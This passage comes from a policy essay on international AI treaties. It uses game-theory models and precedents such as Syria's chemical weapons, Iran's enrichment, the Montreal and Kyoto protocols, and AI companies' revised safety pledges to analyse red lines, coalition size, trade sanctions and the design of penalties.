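The threat still achieved something. In September Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. International inspectors oversaw the removal of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals by June 2014. A few air strikes could not have destroyed that much safely. Syria might have refused if it had been sure that Obama would not attack, but a target with a great deal to lose may give way to a threat that is only fairly likely to be carried out.

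Syria then tested the limits of the prohibition. From 2014, investigators found that its forces were dropping chlorine, which is legal to own because industry uses it, but the convention bans its use as a weapon. Syria had also failed to declare all of its chemical weapons programme. In April 2017 a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, and within days President Trump ordered a strike on a Syrian airbase with 59 cruise missiles. A year later a chlorine attack killed dozens in Douma, and the United States, Britain and France struck Syria again. By then Russia had vetoed the renewal of the investigation that assigned blame for such attacks.

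Obama's red line led to the removal of most of Syria's declared weapons, although he did not use force. Trump enforced his with a missile strike, but this did not prevent another attack. These cases don't settle whether credibility matters, because the two presidents were deterring different things. Syria had a large arsenal to lose in 2013, but by 2017 its arsenal was smaller and hidden, and it had less to fear from a single night of missiles. The convention gave inspectors the right to look and a clear rule to apply, but Syria decided what to declare. An AI treaty that relied on governments to declare their own chips would have the same weakness.

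### The limits AI companies set for themselves

AI companies have set their own red lines and have already had to apply them under competition. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted a policy of pausing development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

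The original pledge committed Anthropic to restraint whatever its rivals did, so it might have received S, the payoff of a state that holds back alone. Under the new policy, Anthropic's restraint depends on what its competitors do, as a player's does in an assurance game. According to *Charbel-Raphael's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the policy also commits Anthropic to match a competitor's efforts to reduce the risks of highly capable models, and to delay deployment until it has done so. If every company had such a policy, one cautious company could lead the rest to match its precautions, but they might also all wait for another company to begin.

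In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Charbel-Raphael accused Anthropic of defecting because it did not announce even a short, symbolic pause in return. However, Anthropic said on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a pause, which a treaty would have to define.

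OpenAI's own red line concerned dangerous abilities. Its Preparedness Framework ranks models by risk, with "Critical" the highest level. In the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI said it would not further develop a model that still posed a critical risk after safeguards. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyberattacks, and it began releasing the model two days later. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced cyber requests.

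OpenAI can argue that it did not break a promise, because it tested the model, announced the result and restricted access, and because its framework always called for judging the risk that remained after safeguards. On that reading, the threshold worked as intended. But "Critical" had once seemed to mean that OpenAI would stop, and when the time came, the company added precautions instead. OpenAI also wrote the rule, ran the tests, judged the safeguards and stood to gain from the release.

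Manheim, in another LessWrong comment, compares such lines to a joke in which officials with a shrinking reservoir move the sign marking the lowest safe water level down another five feet and call it "restructuring the baseline". He thinks red lines are useful only if there is force behind them. That claim is a little too strong for these cases, since OpenAI's threshold did lead it to withhold something valuable from most of its customers, though Anthropic's revision fits his description better.

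Companies' behavior is useful evidence of the temptation to reinterpret a red line when a competitor is close, which governments would also face. It is much weaker evidence of how a treaty would fare, because governments have better means of keeping a promise in several respects. Anthropic made its first pledge alone and could change it without asking anyone, whereas a treaty would bind a rival at the same time and might require notice before withdrawal. A company has no inspectors inside its competitor's laboratories and cannot lawfully sabotage them. It may also break competition law if it agrees with rivals to slow down.

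In some respects, states are in a worse position than companies to keep red lines. A company answers to customers, employees, courts and regulators who can punish it for lying about safety, while the United States and China have no common regulator. A company that falls behind loses money, but a government that falls behind may fear for its survival. Companies keeping their red lines would therefore not show that rival states could keep theirs. Companies' failures to keep them are stronger evidence against unilateral promises than against mutual promises that each side can check.

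### Putting the line in the right place

A red line has to be set well below the dangerous level because a response takes time. Suppose that level is somewhere between 100 and 200 on a test of how well AI does research by itself, and a developer in a hurry can gain 5 points a month. If the other side needs four months to discover a crossing and stop it, the line can be no higher than 80. If the test could also be off by 10 points, the line can be no higher than 70. If inspectors cut the four months to one, the line could rise to 85. Better detection would let both countries use more capable AI, and because they would give up less, they would have less reason to cheat.

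The line also must refer to something the other side can observe, and abilities are harder to observe than large training runs. Governments could combine the two kinds of line by sending inspectors when a run exceeds a certain size and requiring a pause if the inspectors' tests produce a bad result. The tests would need revision as people learned more. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) recommends monitoring AI incidents for this purpose, because incidents show which limits are in the wrong place. The treaty could require both governments to agree to any higher limit, as Scher and colleagues' draft does, so that neither state could call its own violation a revision.

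Finally, each side should know how the other will respond if it crosses the line. Supporters of MAIM accept some vagueness about the trigger, but a leader who has never said what he will do can do very little and still claim to have kept his word. Stating the response in advance makes backing down more embarrassing. It also shows the other state that a small breach will not start a war, which gives that state less reason to hide a breach or strike first out of fear. The response must also be believable, which again favours resuming one's own training over using force.

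Even a line with all these features can fail to achieve its purpose. DW's *Political 'red lines'* describes how Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu drew a red line on a picture of a bomb at the United Nations in September 2012. The line meant that Iran must not complete a certain stage of uranium enrichment, and it implied a threat of military action. Inspectors could measure Iran's stock of uranium, and the line came before Iran had a weapon. Over the following year Iran kept its stock of medium-enriched uranium below the amount people took the line to mean, partly by converting some of it into another form. But it also installed thousands more centrifuges, so it could have crossed the line much faster.

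In 2015 six powers negotiated an agreement with Iran that limited its uranium and centrifuges. The United States left the agreement in 2018. The next year Iran began to exceed the limits in announced steps about 60 days apart. The European parties started the formal dispute process only after the fifth step.

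## How many states must join?

The agreement with Iran began to collapse when one of the seven governments that had negotiated it left. An AI treaty might need many more members, and a state that never joins can race without breaking a promise. Most of the games so far had two players, so a state that stopped cooperating also lost the other side's cooperation. In a larger group, a state can hope that the others will keep cooperating without it.

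### Why a fifth state would stay out

Suppose ten states could each restrain their AI development. Restraint lowers a state's own payoff by 1, but it also makes the world safer, which raises every state's payoff, including its own, by 0.3. If all ten hold back, each gains 10 × 0.3 − 1 = 2. A state that holds back alone loses 1 and gains only 0.3, so without a treaty none does.

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) models a treaty in three stages. First, each state decides separately whether to join. The members then decide together whether to restrain themselves, based on what is best for them as a group. Finally, the outsiders choose to race. Barrett assumes that members always do what they agreed to do.

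| Members | Each member's payoff from restraint | Each outsider's payoff | What the members decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.9 | To race, so every state gets 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | To restrain |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | To restrain |
| 10 | 2.0 | No outsiders | To restrain |

A treaty with four members is stable. If one left, the other three would lose by holding back, so they would stop, and the leaver would get 0 instead of 0.2. With five members, a state that leaves gets 1.2 instead of 0.5, because the other four will continue. For the same reason, no fifth state joins a treaty that already has four. In general, the stable number is the smallest whole number above the cost of restraint divided by the benefit. Here the cost divided by the benefit is 1/0.3, or about 3.33, so the stable number is four, however many states exist.

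Joining is therefore a game of Chicken. Each state would most like to be one of the six outsiders, but it would rather join than see the treaty fail.

Such a treaty achieves a smaller share of the possible gain as the number of states grows. With ten states it produces a total gain of 8 out of a possible 20, and with a hundred it produces 116 out of 2,900. Barrett finds that nearly every country can sustain full cooperation only when there is little to gain from it. If each state's restraint cost it 149 and gave every state a benefit of 1, 150 states could sustain cooperation, but each would gain only 1.

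Repeated dealings don't raise the number. Barrett considers a penalty in which a state that has cheated must restrain itself for a round while the others race. With four states, each punisher gets 0.3 in that round, more than the 0.2 it would get by forgiving the cheater and returning at once to full cooperation. With five, each would get 0.5 by forgiving, which is more than it would get by punishing, so the others forgive, and a state that expects this can cheat.

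Real environmental treaties are much larger than this theory predicts. They average 25 members, and more than three quarters have over five, according to Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*. One explanation is that many of them require little. Barrett (2008) points out in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that almost every country had joined the UN's framework convention on climate change by then and every member complied with it, but it did not require them to cut emissions.

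Harstad offers another explanation. In his model, a treaty limits emissions but lets each country decide how much to invest in green technology. If an expected member stays away, the rest sign only a short agreement and wait for it to return. Countries invest little during a short agreement, because those with cleaner technology would have to accept bigger cuts in the next one. The lost investment harms the absent country too, which gives it a reason to join. The founders of an AI treaty could copy this tactic by offering a long agreement only if certain states took part, although a state that wanted to race might want a short one to expire.

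### One outsider could be enough

Barrett's model assumes identical countries, though he admits real ones differ. Very few states could build frontier AI today, which should help. If one state's restraint were worth 0.6 to every state instead of 0.3, a stable treaty would have two members. The United States and China could then cooperate fully as long as they were the only states able to race. A third state that acquired the ability would stay out, because it would get 1.2 outside the treaty and only 0.8 inside.

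The model also assumes that the benefits add up, so that four cautious states make the world four times as safe as one. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which drafted the treaty on superintelligence, believes that a single careless project outside the agreement could cancel everyone else's restraint. Suppose instead that each state gains 5 only if all hold back, and that restraint still costs 1. No state can then free-ride, because it would lose the 5 too if it stayed out. But a state will join only if it believes there is more than a 20% chance that all the others will. If it thinks each of the others is 90% likely to join, independently of the rest, it will join when there are 15 others (a 21% chance) but not when there are 16 (19%).

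Barrett modelled the eradication of smallpox in roughly this way, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021). A country has good reason to eliminate the disease at home once every other country has done so, and the world had eradicated it by 1980. Superintelligence differs in that a government might well want it, whereas no government wanted smallpox. A government that thought its own project was safe would not expect to lose the 5 by racing.

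Restraint in one country may also push work into another. The MIRI team worries that researchers would move to countries outside the treaty and that members would secretly place laboratories there. If a quarter of the work each state gave up reappeared abroad, the benefit of its restraint would fall from 0.3 to 0.225. Four members would then no longer gain by holding back, and the treaty would need five.

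### More states, the same few factories

The number of states that could spoil a treaty will probably grow. The 100,000 chips for the large training run described earlier would cost about $3 billion at 2025 prices. If the compute needed keeps falling by two-thirds each year, about 1,200 chips costing less than $40 million could produce an equally capable model four years from now. DeepSeek has already shown that a follower can quickly narrow the gap with the leaders. Computing power is also spreading, which is one reason for the American chip rule of November 2026.

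The supply of new chips still depends on TSMC, ASML and a few other companies. Of the three main memory makers, SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean and Micron is American. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could therefore deny new chips to almost every other country. China is the main exception because it is trying to reproduce every step itself, though the MIRI team says its progress is slow.

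The team also expects outsiders' existing chips to wear out or become obsolete, but that may not be enough. If an outsider lost 20% of its chips each year while the compute needed for a given ability fell to a third, its remaining chips could still do 2.4 times as much as the year before. The treaty would therefore have to slow research as well as block sales. In its draft, the MIRI team tries to slow research by forbidding members' citizens and companies to fund, teach or assist banned research anywhere. The team thinks a country with few chips would need many years of its own research to overcome the coalition's advantage.

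### Making outsiders want to join

Some treaties take effect only after a certain number of states have ratified them. A threat to abandon the treaty unless all ten states ratify would probably not be credible. If nine ratified and the tenth refused, the nine would get 1.7 each by going ahead, so they would probably drop the requirement. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions, had a clause of this kind, and Barrett thinks it did little to change behaviour. Such a clause is more useful when states would like to join if enough others did, because no state then has to restrict itself before the others do.

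Trade restrictions can create that situation. *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements* (Barrett, 1997) finds that a believable threat of sanctions may secure full cooperation if the treaty also has a minimum-participation clause. Suppose members of the ten-state treaty stop trading certain goods with outsiders, and each state loses 0.2 for every partner it can no longer trade with.

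| Other states that have joined | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 0.9 |

Once seven other states have joined, an eighth does better by joining too. A treaty that took effect with eight members would therefore attract the last two, and no state would lose any trade. If losing a trading partner reduced a state's payoff by only 0.05, the state would always do better by staying out.

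The threat could also start a trade war. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) argue in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* that outsiders could not credibly promise not to retaliate against tariffs. They also ran a laboratory experiment in which players could make trade cooperation depend on contributions to a common good. Groups tried this link less often when it needed a majority than when any single player could impose it, but they coordinated more successfully and did better overall.

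### Montreal and Kyoto

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows how well this can work. Its members agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and to ban trade with non-members in CFCs and products containing them. The protocol began with 24 countries, and every member of the UN eventually ratified it, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*. Developed countries had stopped using CFCs by 1995 and the rest by 2010. As of 2008, no member had needed to impose the trade ban.

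Barrett thinks countries believed the threat of a trade ban because the ban would also have helped the members that imposed it. Without one, factories could have moved to non-member countries and sold CFCs back to members. Withholding AI chips from an outsider would similarly help members by slowing a country whose AI development might endanger them. A tariff on the outsider's cars or wine would only put pressure on it, and would hurt members' own consumers.

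Montreal's negotiators also considered banning products that were made with CFCs but didn't contain them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs, but experts judged this unworkable. The MIRI team's plan to ban imports of AI services from non-members could be as hard to enforce, because a customer cannot tell from a chatbot's answers how much compute went into training it.

Kyoto had no comparable penalty for staying out. The United States refused to ratify it. China and India joined, but the treaty did not limit their emissions, and Russia received a limit far above what it was emitting. After the American refusal, Canada and Japan feared that industry would move abroad. They would ratify only with generous credit for the carbon their forests absorbed, which reduced the emissions cuts they had to make.

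The Kyoto Protocol's penalty for missing a target was also weak. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, but it could demand a looser limit for that period as a condition of taking part. Canada's emissions in 2005 were 30% above its target, and in 2011 it announced that it would leave the protocol. The later Paris Agreement relies on voluntary pledges, which countries make knowing that nobody will punish them for falling short (State of the Planet, 2019).

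The Montreal Protocol also addressed an easier problem. Barrett estimates that every industrial country would have gained by banning CFCs even if no other country had, and the companies that made CFCs were well placed to sell the substitutes. If the American and Chinese governments each thought they would gain by restricting frontier AI even if the other did not, they would hardly need a treaty with each other. They would still need one to bring in other countries, and Montreal is a better model for doing that than for ending a race between the two leaders.

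### Technology in exchange for restraint

Rich members of the Montreal Protocol also paid poorer ones to comply, contributing $2.27 billion to a fund for this purpose by July 2007. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett cautions that payments alone achieve almost nothing when a treaty has to be self-enforcing, because they replace one problem with another. In the ten-state example, four members would together gain 1.2 if a fifth state held back, and 0.7 would be enough to compensate that state, but each member would prefer the other three to pay.

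The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers technology instead of money. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return, the treaty recognises their right to civil nuclear energy and commits other members to cooperate with them on it. The recognised nuclear powers also promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Nearly every country joined, but India and Pakistan stayed out and built nuclear weapons. In 2008 the main supplier countries agreed to sell India civil nuclear technology anyway. A benefit attracts members only if outsiders cannot get it, but the suppliers cared more about India's friendship and business than about reserving the technology for members.

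The MIRI team proposes a similar exchange for AI, in which members could use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial purposes. Remote access is easier to withdraw than a reactor, because a country that broke the rules could lose it the same day. The offer would be worth less to a country that feared the United States or China might cut it off over an unrelated dispute.

### A penalty can keep honest states away

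A treaty has to persuade states to make serious commitments when they ratify, to remain members and to comply. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* treats these three tasks separately. Barrett thinks participation is the hardest part. In his model, the worst a cheating member can do to the others is act as if it had left, so a treaty that makes states want to stay also makes them want to comply.

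But he assumes everyone can see what everyone else does. A state that secretly cheated on an AI treaty could do more harm than one that openly stayed out, because the others would hold back, believing it was doing the same. It might also use chips it had received as a member.

A simple model from 2026 shows how the two decisions can conflict. Its players are AI developers, but the same reasoning applies to governments. In its example, membership is worth 0.48 and following the rules takes away 0.20. A cheat avoids that loss and gains another 0.35, but loses 0.10 by hiding the violation, so before any penalty it is 0.45 better off than an honest member. Inspectors catch a cheat half the time and wrongly penalise an honest member 6% of the time. The first row of the table is the model's own example, and each of the other rows changes one figure.

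| Chance that a cheat is penalised | Chance that an honest member is penalised | Smallest penalty that deters cheating | Largest penalty honest members will accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 1.02 | 4.67 |
| 75% | 6% | 0.65 | 4.67 |
| 15% | 6% | 5.00 | 4.67 |
| 50% | 3% | 0.96 | 9.33 |

A heavier penalty deters cheating, but it also makes membership riskier for honest states. In the third row no penalty works, because one large enough to stop cheats would drive honest members away. In the model, better detection allows a smaller penalty without harming honest members, and fewer false accusations both discourage cheating and make membership safer. Real inspections, however, may expose military and commercial secrets, which would make membership less valuable.

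A heavy penalty also makes a treaty harder to start. The model assumes that membership becomes more valuable as the treaty covers more of the world's frontier AI. With a penalty of 1.46, a developer joins once the treaty covers 36% of frontier AI, but with a penalty of 3, it joins only at about 48%. A new treaty could begin with modest penalties and increase them as it grew, as long as early members knew about the planned increases when they signed.

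### Who should go first?

The best argument for beginning with the United States and China is that no treaty can stop the race without them, and two states can sustain a bargain that would fail among ten. The MIRI team expects them to pay for much of the early monitoring, when it is most expensive, which would make joining cheaper for smaller countries. Most countries with many advanced chips also depend on trade with one or both of them. If the United States and China acted together, the other countries would be in much the same position as the last two states in the trade example.

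Other governments may resent rules that two rivals wrote for them. When Britain brought climate change before the UN Security Council, many countries without a seat there were angry that the debate had not stayed in the General Assembly, where each has a vote. The Tribune fears that the dialogue between Washington and Beijing could eventually become an attempt to set rules for everyone else. India has long argued that AI governance must not make the gap between leading countries and the rest permanent, and a low limit on training could do that. The MIRI team's draft would even allow sabotage against states that never joined, and it would be easier to defend if those states had helped to write it.

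The alternative is for middle powers to form a coalition first and then press the United States and China to join. The best argument for this is that the two have agreed to nothing binding, and other countries need not wait for them. The Tribune's column argues that U.S.-Chinese competition for foreign markets gives countries such as India some leverage, which they should use now to help define an AI "incident" and a dangerous "capability threshold". The 20 countries behind the September declaration have started work on common standards.

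A coalition could also change the two leaders' payoffs. It could lower T by promising to cut off whichever leader raced while the other held back, and raise S by giving the cautious one favourable access to chips and markets. This would be safer than relying on either leader to sabotage the other.

The coalition's members would also need a great deal of nerve, because many of them rely on the United States for their defence and would have to be as willing to penalise it as China. The United States and China are recruiting members for rival groups. India belongs to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains, and has stayed out of WAICO, an AI organisation led by China. A country that gives up little by accepting limits on frontier training can sign easily, but its signing puts little pressure on others. India, Japan, Britain and South Korea did not sign the September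 declaration. The coalition loses the most leverage from South Korea's absence, because two of the three companies that dominate the memory market for AI chips are South Korean.
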